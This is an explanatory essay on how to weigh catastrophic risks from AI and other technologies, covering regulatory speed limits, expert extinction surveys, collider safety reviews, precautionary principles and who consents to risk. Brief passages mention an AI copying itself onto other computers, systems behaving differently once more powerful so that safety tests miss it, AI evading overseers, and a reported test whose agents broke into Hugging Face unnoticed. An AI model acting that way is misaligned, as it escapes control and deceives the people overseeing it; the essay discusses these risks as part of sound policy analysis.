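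In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can't scale it back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but cares less about the harm or stands to gain more from success. They propose an adaptive speed limit, under which the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the company to go further. The company pays no tax below that limit, and the limit changes as the regulator learns more.

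Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule guarantees society a better result across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences their model allows. If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than follow its own judgment, and the limit holds the company to that judgment. If the company goes more slowly than the limit allows, it has probably learned something worrying or expects to. Since the company is more willing to take risks than the regulator, the regulator would have wanted to slow down too.

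This also makes the rule easier to keep. Under other rules, a company might stop early in the hope that the regulator will loosen them. Under the speed limit, stopping early gives the regulator no reason to do so, because it is a sign that stopping was wise. Among the rules that give the best guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace.

The limit matters most when harms are rare and extreme. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), explains how a little learning can be worse than none. Suppose again that a technology brings 10 of benefit whether or not it is harmful, and does 40 of damage if it is, but the company counts only half of the damage. Society should use the technology only if the probability of harm is below 25 percent, but the company will use it at anything below 50 percent. At 55 percent, neither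 would use it. If a few months without incident then rightly lower the estimate to 45 percent, the company goes ahead while the risk is still too high for society, which faces an expected loss of 8.

They apply this to Sam Altman's claim that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. Gradual release can help, but a company may still become confident too soon. The same caution applies to their own remark that the 2023 call to pause AI seems premature in hindsight because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. If the danger is a rare disaster, a few years without one are weak evidence that it won't happen.

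The proof doesn't show how strict a speed limit should be. The regulator has to set the limit using its own estimate of the danger, and if that estimate is much too low, the limit will be too loose. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it. They also model a single company rather than several racing each other.

### What a small trial can reveal

The trial in the two-period example was worth 7.4 because it was certain to reveal any harm. A trial that can miss harm could lead people to expand a dangerous technology. Such a trial is better than adopting at once only if it has at least a 73 percent chance of detecting the harm. If the chance is only 10 percent, as Gans's model implies for a trial at one-tenth scale, a trial that finds no harm lowers the probability of harm from 20 percent to about 18 percent. Expanding would still be a mistake, so the trial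 would achieve almost nothing.

Small trials are especially likely to miss rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 patients has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no deaths from it. Other harms appear only at large scale. One bank can safely use a program that sells shares whenever prices fall, but if every bank uses it, they may all sell at once and cause a crash. A trial at one bank, however long, would not reveal this. Bostrom's proposed safety tests have a similar weakness if a system behaves differently once it has more power.

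People also have to be able to stop the trial. A few mirror bacteria released into a field as a test could multiply and spread, so the experiment might not stay small. An AI system that could copy itself onto other computers would raise the same problem.

In such cases, a smaller trial may not reduce the possible loss. If running the technology at one-tenth scale carried the same 20 percent chance of losing the full 80, the trial would be worth 1 − 16 + 8, or −7, which is worse than never using the technology. People would have to learn about the danger without a trial, as Adamala and her colleagues did when they worked out from known biology what a mirror bacterium might do.

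## Disputed probabilities, extreme losses and precaution

Every calculation so far has required assuming a probability of catastrophe. For AI, the usual way to get a better estimate is to ask experts in the field.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The largest survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In December 2024 it asked researchers who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10 percent and an average of 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

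*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) described the previous round, which covered 2,778 researchers. The 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 percent and an average of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median then doubled within about a year, while the average hardly moved. Because people favor round numbers, a small change of opinion can push the median from 5 to 10 percent.

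The average matters more than the median for a one-off decision. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 39 percent puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, the same as someone who is sure the risk is 20 percent. A government that trusted all the researchers equally would therefore use their average, 18 percent. But a few careless high answers can raise an average a lot, and nobody knows which answers were careless.

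Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people invited to the latest survey replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The wording of the questions also matters. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the same chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. The two events are so similar that a gap of 56 years is hard to explain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions an even larger gap in the previous round. Estimates of the probability of extinction might also depend on how the question is worded.

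The survey question also combines different outcomes and sets no deadline. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilization and from permanent disempowerment, in which people might live comfortably but never again control their future. Extinction requires the most explanation because people live in many places and some might adapt to almost any disaster. A researcher could answer 18 percent to the survey and, without contradiction, think extinction itself much less likely.

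In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that he was giving a personal view and considers the risk from current models low. In interviews described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10 percent, which he considers absurdly high. The interviewers found the interviewees through their own contacts and admit that the sample isn't representative.

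Other 10 percent estimates refer to much smaller disasters. MIT Sloan (2026) announced a study of 272 AI experts from 37 countries. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that, if nobody adds safeguards, these experts see a 10 percent chance of AI causing more than a million deaths within five years or more than $100 billion in losses, a sum that a single bad hurricane can cost.

Professional forecasters have been much less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median "superforecaster" (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The two groups argued for months, but their estimates hardly moved closer together.

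Their record on AI since then gives some reason to discount the lower figure. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. An AI did so in July 2025. Still, forecasters can underestimate how fast AI will improve without underestimating how dangerous it will be.

### Whether such numbers have any basis

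Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that predictions of extinction are not. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she compares unfalsifiable claims to religious arguments. No outcome could refute Hubinger's estimate, since an event with a 10 percent chance usually doesn't happen, but this is also true of an estimate of 0.1 percent. People can test the reasoning behind either estimate, for example by checking whether AI systems evade their overseers or can help a novice make a virus.

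*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper objection. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI, and a probability has little meaning if nobody can say what it is a probability of. When a company tests a drug, by contrast, doctors already know what liver damage is and only need to find out how often the drug causes it. The paper proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Insurers in the United States already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, they estimated their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta containing 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive cesium.

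This could help correct both complacency and exaggeration, because a vague fear sometimes looks much less plausible once somebody has to fill in the details. But people can sometimes estimate a total without listing its parts. The owner of a hundred-year-old house can be fairly sure that something will need repair this year even if he can't guess what. Whether the risk from AI can be estimated this way is part of the dispute.

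Some skeptics do estimate the risk, though in words rather than numbers. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. They argue that a superintelligent system would have reason to keep people alive, because AI depends on them to mine metals, make chips and run power stations. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, and people could intervene at each step toward one. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University says in the Scripps News article that a virus designed by AI would more likely fail than work, because so many steps in making it have to go right.

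These are good reasons to lower an estimate, but they assume that people notice when they have reached a checkpoint. The researchers who ran the OpenAI test in July didn't know that its agents were breaking into Hugging Face, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. An AI that depended on people could also destroy them by mistake, as people have ruined fisheries they depended on.

In an interview quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade not unreasonable, but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Decisions often have to be made on such estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. They had no large trials to rely on either, but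 their managers still had to judge the risk and choose between launching and waiting.

How much it matters that the estimates are rough depends on the limit they are compared with. With 10 percent growth and a γ of 2, Jones's limit was 4.9 percent, so the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and Hinton's 10 percent lead to opposite decisions. Both estimates are too high to go ahead under Growiec and Prettner's main limit of 0.28 percent, and both are low enough under Bostrom's 97 percent. People who disagree about the probability should first check whether they also disagree about the limit.

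### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a report calculates that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why readers shouldn't adopt that figure as their own. The report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

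P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

If an argument that puts the risk at one in a billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and the chance of disaster given such a flaw is also one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported risk. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is only one in ten thousand, the total risk is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported risk. In both cases, almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

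Assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff, who know that lives depend on their arithmetic, get about 1 or 2 percent of drug doses wrong. Scientists can also apply sound physics too narrowly. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed a member of its crew.

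This correction hardly affects a risk that is already large. If an argument puts the risk at 10 percent, a small chance that it is flawed leaves the total close to 10 percent. For AI, the correction matters most for people who are very confident. Suppose a skeptic's argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1-in-10 chance that the argument is flawed. If the risk would be 5 percent in that case, the skeptic should accept a total risk of about 0.5 percent. The correction also lowers pessimists' estimates. Someone whose argument puts the risk at 99 percent should lower that to about 81 percent if the argument has a 1-in-5 chance of being flawed and the risk would then be 10 percent.

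### The collider reviews

Physicists have had to apply this kind of reasoning to their own machines. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in 2000 at Brookhaven in New York State, some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a clump of exotic matter that could turn the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists replied mainly that cosmic rays have caused collisions at least as violent for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

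One difficulty is that debris from a cosmic ray collision usually flies off at great speed, whereas a collider might leave a slow strangelet with time to react with ordinary matter. Arnon Dar and colleagues therefore calculated how many strangelets cosmic rays would create in open space, how many would slow down and end up in new stars, and how many exploding stars astronomers should then see. They concluded that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

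Their calculation takes about 30 steps. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, which is more than a million times the calculated risk. The wider argument did contain an error. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. They corrected for this by comparing the Earth's age with the ages of other planets, and still got a yearly risk below one in a trillion.

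The physicist Adrian Kent criticized the reviewers in 2004 for calling their limits reassuring without asking how low a limit ought to be. A risk of 2 in 100 million over ten years, multiplied by 6 billion people, is an expected loss of 120 lives. The most cautious limit in Brookhaven's own review allowed an expected loss of 60,000. Kent thought that, to be consistent with the rules on radiation, the yearly risk would have to be no more than one in a quadrillion (10^−15), even without counting future generations. The reviewers could fairly answer that these were upper limits and that they had theoretical reasons to think the true risk was far lower. But the reassurance then came from the theory rather than the limits, so someone had to judge how likely the theory was to be wrong.

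In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner tried a full cost-benefit analysis of the collider. For illustration, he assumed a 1 in 10 million chance each year that it would destroy humanity, and he valued that loss at $600 trillion. The resulting expected cost of $60 million a year turned the modest net benefit he had guessed for the collider into a net loss. His $600 trillion is only $100,000 for each person then alive, a hundredth of what American agencies use to value a life. The benefits were just as hard to value, since nobody knows what a discovery in particle physics is worth. Posner also objected that the people who judged the risk were physicists, who wanted the experiments to go ahead.

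CERN, the European physics laboratory, commissioned a more careful study for its Large Hadron Collider, where the main fear was a black hole. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments. Any tiny black hole should evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that became trapped inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If it neither evaporated nor stayed charged, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

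Using several arguments like this reduces the chance that all of them are wrong. If three independent arguments each have a 1-in-100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But these arguments share some physics and the same two authors, so their failures aren't fully independent.

Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano put it at less than 10^−40 at a conference. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is so much larger. Ord and colleagues calculated how safe the collider would have to be if society accepted an expected loss of 1,000 lives. Even if the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below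 0.15 percent, and they saw no evidence for putting it so low.

That demand may be too strict. Most flawed safety arguments are about experiments that are in fact safe, including the argument in which Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The collider has now run for years without harm, as one would expect if the risk had been either zero or 1 in 1,000.

### Losses without a limit

Economists faced a related problem with climate change, because the social cost of carbon depends heavily on how they treat a small chance of extreme warming. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss may have no limit, a result he called the dismal theorem.

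Utility curvature means that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who consume less. For a person whose consumption is *c*, the extra unit's value is proportional to c^(−γ), where γ measures the curvature. When γ is 2, a person whose consumption falls by half values an extra dollar four times as much as before, and one whose consumption falls by 90% values it a hundred times as much.

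Suppose future consumption is uncertain and its logarithm follows a bell curve. Let the center of the curve be today's consumption, and let σ measure how wide the curve is. The expected value of one extra unit in the future, compared with its value today, is then

e^(γ²σ²/2),

which is e^(2σ²) when γ is 2. For a narrow curve with σ at 0.1, this is 1.02, so uncertainty hardly matters. It is 7.4 when σ is 1, about 3,000 when σ is 2, and about 66 million when σ is 3.

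Weitzman's argument rests mainly on the fact that nobody knows σ. People have never measured the climate during anything like the coming change, so they have to average over all the values of σ that the limited data allow. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that σ is 2, a 1-in-a-million chance that it is 3 and a 1-in-a-billion chance that it is 4. These contribute about 3, 66 and 79,000 to the average loss. The probabilities shrink by a factor of a thousand each time, but the losses grow faster. When people estimate σ from a limited number of observations, the probability of very large values falls even more slowly than in this example, so the average is infinite.

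Taken literally, Weitzman's result implies that people today should give up almost everything to send a little more consumption to the future. Weitzman didn't recommend that. He added a limit on how bad the loss of civilization could be, which makes the answer finite. He pointed out that the answer then depends mostly on that limit and on the thickness of the tail, which is how slowly the probabilities fall as outcomes get worse. His example was a 1 percent chance of eventual warming above 20 degrees Celsius. Climate scientists have since become more confident that such extremes are very unlikely, but they can't rule them out.

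William Nordhaus replied the same year that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. Extra consumption has to become infinitely valuable as people approach destitution, the tail has to be thick enough, and people have to be unable to learn and change course in time. He thought the first condition conflicted with how people behave. If it held, nobody would accept even a small risk of death for a modest reward, yet people do so when they cross a road to save a few dollars. He also doubted the last condition, because governments that saw extreme warming coming could cut emissions. Their slow response since 1990 makes it less certain that they would.

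Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), capped the value of an extra unit of consumption. With that cap, a thin-tailed distribution of climate outcomes can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. A 5 percent chance of a very bad outcome may be reason enough to cut emissions. He also noted that the world faces other possible catastrophes, such as nuclear terrorism and engineered diseases, and people can't spend nearly all their income on preventing each one.

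The earlier growth models give another reason to agree with Nordhaus and Pindyck. In Jones's formula with γ at 2, satisfaction is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is 1 for the average American. Satisfaction falls below zero when a person consumes less than about $5,700 a year, which in his model means their life is worse than being dead. Billions of people live on less than that, and they plainly don't prefer death. Economists fitted these formulas to the choices of fairly comfortable people, so the formulas are a poor guide to life at near-zero consumption, where the infinity arises.

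The theorem doesn't apply directly to human extinction, which Jones counts as a finite loss, but Weitzman's warning still applies. When most of the expected loss comes from outcomes nobody has observed, two careful analysts with the same data can reach very different answers because they guessed differently about the extremes.

### Tiny probabilities that dictate every choice

If we count huge losses in proportion to their size, a clever person can exploit us. In "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), Bostrom imagines a robber who has forgotten his weapon and instead promises to use magic to give his victim an enormous number of happy days in exchange for the victim's wallet. The victim doesn't believe him, but the robber can keep raising the offer until even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that he is honest seems to be worth the money.

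Richards and colleagues think some arguments about AI treat extinction as an infinite loss, so that any probability above zero makes it more important than every other problem. They point out that people don't set priorities this way, and that society, for example, spends little on deflecting asteroids. They also suspect that most AI researchers don't believe the warnings about extinction, since these researchers keep working on AI and don't want governments to outlaw the equipment it requires.

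The last point is weak, because someone can fear a technology and still think it better to stay. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. The asteroid comparison also depends on the probability. Ord and colleagues put the yearly chance of a large asteroid impact at about one in a billion, while Hubinger's estimate for an AI catastrophe averages about 1 percent a year. Even if his estimate is 10,000 times too high, AI is still a thousand times as likely to cause a catastrophe as an asteroid. *Big Bang, Low Bar* gives a similar reply to the mugging objection, noting that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

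The simplest rule, ignoring every probability below some cutoff, lets small risks add up. A country that ignored any risk below one in a million could allow 100,000 experiments that each had a one-in-2-million chance of killing everyone, for a combined risk of about 5 percent.

Ord and colleagues suggest a better filter, which is to check whether there is a plausible mechanism for the harm. Dropping a pencil might destroy the world in some way nobody has thought of, but not dropping it might do so too. With no plausible mechanism on either side, the two possibilities cancel out. The same reasoning applies to the robber, who might as easily punish people for giving in. It doesn't apply to AI or engineered viruses, because people can describe how the harm would happen and look for evidence about each step.

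### Three versions of precaution

Many people think that a precautionary principle should replace expected value when the stakes are this high and the probability estimates this poor. Under the mildest version, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Anyone who uses expected value can accept this, since a risk doesn't have to be certain to be worth reducing.

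A stronger version is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. Used everywhere, it would be absurd. A person offered either one dollar for certain or a million dollars with a one-in-a-billion chance of nothing would have to take the one dollar. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), therefore limits the rule to cases that meet conditions he takes from John Rawls:

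- People have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they might gain beyond the outcome that the cautious choice guarantees.
- The other choices could have outcomes they can't accept.

Gardiner adds that the threats have to be realistic, which excludes the pencil.

Mirror bacteria fit these conditions very well. Nobody can calculate the danger, the gain is small (some drugs would be cheaper to make), and the worst case is an unstoppable plague. A permanent ban on advanced AI fits them badly. The probabilities are also unreliable, but what AI might add matters a great deal to someone with an incurable disease. The cautious choice also guarantees very little, because people without AI could still die in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. A delay of a few months fits better, since it gives up much less. Gardiner's conditions are therefore more useful for judging particular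 steps than for judging AI as a whole.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle forbids every choice. Keeping a new drug off the market until it is proved safe protects people from its side effects, but some patients die without it. If the principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm, it forbids both approving the drug and withholding it. Sunstein argues that people think the principle gives an answer only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

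In the debate over AI, for example, strong precaution would support both sides equally. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen argued that holding AI back would lead to preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder." Those who want to slow AI down fear that going ahead will kill everyone.

This objection defeats a principle that forbids all serious risks, but not one that ranks them. Sunstein himself later defended special precautions against catastrophes, provided that people also count the precautions' costs and the new dangers they create. Losing a year of medical progress and losing humanity are both serious harms, but the second is far larger and irreversible.

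Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, and four co-authors argue in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) that precaution should be reserved for risks of ruin, meaning harm that is irreversible and able to spread through the whole world. In such cases they reject cost-benefit analysis and require the people who want to act to show that the action is safe. Their main reason is that repeated risks add up. A gambler who takes a 1-in-10,000 risk of losing everything will probably be fine, but if he takes it 10,000 times, he has a 63 percent chance of ruin. No winnings make up for this, because a ruined gambler can't keep playing.

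Advanced AI seems to be the kind of risk they have in mind, since software can copy itself across borders and developers keep training more powerful systems. Repetition is a good argument against taking such risks habitually, but a weaker one against a single step that would end the danger. Some people hope that a well-controlled superintelligence would be such a step. Halting development also means taking a risk repeatedly, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model.

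The burden of proof is also a problem, because arguments so often turn out to be flawed that nobody can prove a new technology carries zero risk. Taleb and his co-authors applied their rule to genetically modified crops, which farmers had by then grown for almost twenty years. Most scientific reviews have found these crops no more dangerous than ordinary ones, and it is unclear what further evidence would have satisfied the rule. A workable version has to state what evidence would be enough, which requires choosing an acceptable probability after all.

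### Deaths from avoiding nuclear power

Misplaced caution can cause deaths, and in the case of nuclear power economists can estimate how many. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that coal power in Europe kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, nearly all through air pollution. Gas kills about 3, and nuclear power fewer than 0.1, including accidents. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing one with coal plants would cause about 200 more deaths each year.

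Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013) did this calculation for the whole world. They took the electricity that reactors produced between 1971 and 2009, assumed that fossil fuels, mostly coal, would have produced it otherwise, and multiplied it by the number of deaths those fuels cause per unit of electricity. They estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths and caused about 4,900. The true number of lives saved may be lower, because without reactors some countries would have built dams or used less electricity.

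Researchers who study actual shutdowns don't have to guess what a whole world without reactors would look like. Germany quickly closed about half of its nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power plants to train a statistical model of how each plant responds to demand and prices, then estimated how the plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost power. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the total cost was about $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 gives a lower cost of 3 to 8 billion euros a year. Even at the lower cost, policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the danger of accidents to think the closures worthwhile.

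After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its reactors and imported fossil fuels, which raised the price of electricity. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a working paper by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, compares regions and finds that where prices rose more, people used less electricity in cold weather and more of them died. It estimates at least 1,280 extra deaths in the 21 largest cities between 2011 and 2014, more than radiation from the accident is likely to cause.

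Kharecha and Sato (2019) calculated that Germany and Japan could have prevented about 28,000 deaths between 2011 and 2017 by cutting coal power instead of nuclear. Taleb and his co-authors don't apply their precautionary rule to nuclear power, because an accident at one reactor harms a region and can't spread worldwide.

For AI, the deaths that caution causes are harder to count, because AI would not save all of the 170,000 people who die every day. If a six-month delay deprived people of medicine that would have prevented one death in ten, about 3.1 million people would die because of it. That equals the expected loss from a 0.04 percent chance that all 8.3 billion people alive die. Counting only deaths among living people, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent should favor the delay even if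 it removes only 1/250 of that risk, whereas a superforecaster who puts it at 0.38 percent should want the delay to remove about a tenth.

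## Who gains, who bears the risk and who decides

A planner who adds up everyone's gains and losses may find that a technology is worth its risk even though it would leave most people worse off. The total doesn't show who benefits or who bears the risk, and the people who decide may have much more to gain than everyone else.

### Private and social break-even risk

Suppose a developer gains 10 if a technology succeeds and loses at most 5 in a catastrophe, while society as a whole, including the developer, gains 50 or loses 1,000. If not proceeding is worth 0, the developer breaks even when

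(1 − *p*) × 10 = *p* × 5,

which gives a risk of 10/15, or 67 percent. Society breaks even at 50/1,050, or 4.8 percent. At any risk between those two figures, the developer gains by going ahead and society loses. At 20 percent, for example, the developer has an expected gain of 7 and society an expected loss of 160. The same kind of gap makes private firms adopt too early in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

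The developer's loss is small because a company can't lose more than it owns. Jones calculates that a 1 percent risk of death costs each person $100,000. For Americans alone, that comes to about $34 trillion, which no company could pay. The threat of a lawsuit also can't deter a company from risking extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

Charging the developer in advance could work better. The developer would have the same break-even risk as society if the government charged it the expected harm to other people minus their expected benefit. At a risk of 20 percent, the charge would be 199 − 32, or 167, and the developer would give up. At 2 percent, the charge would be negative, so the government should subsidize the developer. The government would have to know the risk to set the charge.

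Even when society as a whole has an expected gain, most people may have an expected loss. Suppose society consists of 100 people who would each lose 10 in a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, ten of them share a gain of 45 and the other ninety share a gain of 5. At a 3 percent risk of catastrophe, society's expected gain is 18.5. Each of the ten has an expected gain of about 4.1, and each of the ninety has an expected loss of about 0.25.

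The ten could pay the ninety enough to leave everybody better off. Economists often call a policy efficient if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. But the ninety benefit only if the ten actually pay them, and the ten would have to do so before the launch, because afterwards the ninety might be dead.

A favorable bet does not give anyone the right to make it with other people's property. If a man secretly stakes his neighbor's savings on a coin flip that pays three to one, the neighbor can justifiably be angry, even if the bet wins. Drivers also impose small risks on pedestrians without asking them, but this is easier to justify because most pedestrians also ride in cars and drivers carry insurance. Neither reason applies well to a technology that could kill everyone and whose profits go mainly to a few companies.

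### Voluntary and involuntary risks

In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" (1969), Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure how much risk people accept. He assumed that society had already found a roughly acceptable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so accident records would reveal it. For each activity, he divided the number of deaths by the hours people were exposed to the danger. He estimated the benefit from what people spent on the activity or what it added to their income.

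Starr concluded that people accept risks from voluntary activities, such as skiing, that are about a thousand times as great as the involuntary risks they accept for the same benefit. By that ratio, someone who would choose to take a 1 percent risk would accept only a 1-in-100,000 risk for the same benefit if somebody else imposed it. He also found that the acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

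Starr's method treats every risk that people live with as one they accept. But a miner may not know how dangerous his job is, or may have no other job to go to. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly, having 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses rate 30 activities and technologies. They thought most of the risks were already too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption.

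They did want stricter standards for involuntary risks, but also for risks that were unfamiliar, poorly understood or outside their control. Slovic and his colleagues later argued that these features, along with the potential for catastrophe, explained much of what Starr had attributed to voluntariness. Starr's factor of a thousand is therefore unreliable. But this criticism hardly makes the risk of an AI catastrophe more acceptable, because that risk has all of these features.

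### Why people would choose different dates

Even if everyone agreed on the size of the risk, they would disagree about how much of it to accept. In Jones's formula with γ at 2, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption to the average American, 2.5 to someone who consumes half as much and 13 to someone who consumes twice as much. With 10 percent growth, the highest acceptable yearly extinction risk is therefore 1.7 percent for the average American, 4 percent for the poorer person and 0.8 percent for the richer one.

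This assumes that the poor share fully in the growth. If the poorer person's consumption grew by only 2 percent a year, his limit would fall to 0.8 percent too. A poor person therefore has reason to favor the gamble only if he expects some of the winnings. (The formula also can't be trusted for the very poorest people, whose lives it values at less than nothing.)

The best time to launch also depends on a person's age. Under the earlier timing rule, if the initial risk is 50 percent and safety research lowers it at a rate of 0.1 a year, a person with 10 years left to live should want an immediate launch, while a person with 60 years left should want to wait about 12 years. The true gap between young and old is probably wider, because the rule assumes a constant death rate, whereas a 20-year-old is very unlikely to die in the next few decades.

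Bostrom adds that many people think a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. He argues that this favors an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may die before the odds improve. He thinks people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger.

Bostrom argues that a 75-year-old can be badly off despite having already had a long life. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a drug, when there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it just because he has lived less so far.

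Bostrom takes more seriously the view that about 70 years make a full life and that further years add little. If that is right, people should wait much longer, because the young could lose most of a full life and the old have little left to gain. He replies that extra years look unattractive today mainly because old people are often ill and lonely, which the technology might change. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

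That is a good reply, but his argument from priority has another weakness. He decides who is worst off by looking at how people would fare without superintelligence. A five-year-old killed by a failed launch would have had a much shorter life than the pensioners the launch was meant to save. Someone who gives priority to whoever ends up worst off therefore has a reason for more caution. The argument also assumes that treatments would soon reach the poor, but new medicines usually reach the rich first.

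### Averages and consent

The 97 percent threshold shows how an average can obscure what happens to individuals. One reader pressed the earlier objection about killing some people so that others can live for centuries. Killing 97 percent of people to give the rest 1,400 more years would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 42.

Bostrom replied that the threshold shows when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable. He said his later models include some of what the simple one omits. He also suggested that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue. And a lottery would give everyone the same chance but leave winners and losers with very unequal lives.

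These are real differences, but the distinction between killing people and allowing them to die applies better to a government that declines to interfere than to a company that launches the system.

In Bostrom's comparison with surgery, the patient consents to the operation. Nobody could consent for all of humanity, and a person who refused the risk of an AI catastrophe could not escape it. But requiring everyone's agreement would give each of 8.3 billion people a veto. A single refusal would deny the technology to a dying patient who wanted it and had not agreed to wait.

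Unanimous consent is impossible for either choice, so the nearest substitute is a political process. People could insist that developers disclose the danger, that governments answerable to voters approve the most dangerous steps, and that someone outside the company can stop them. This is much weaker than a patient's consent, because most people in India and Nigeria cannot vote in American elections but would die in the same catastrophe. The acceptable risk should be lower when consent is weaker, so a risk limit that a patient might choose for himself is too high for a company to choose for everyone.

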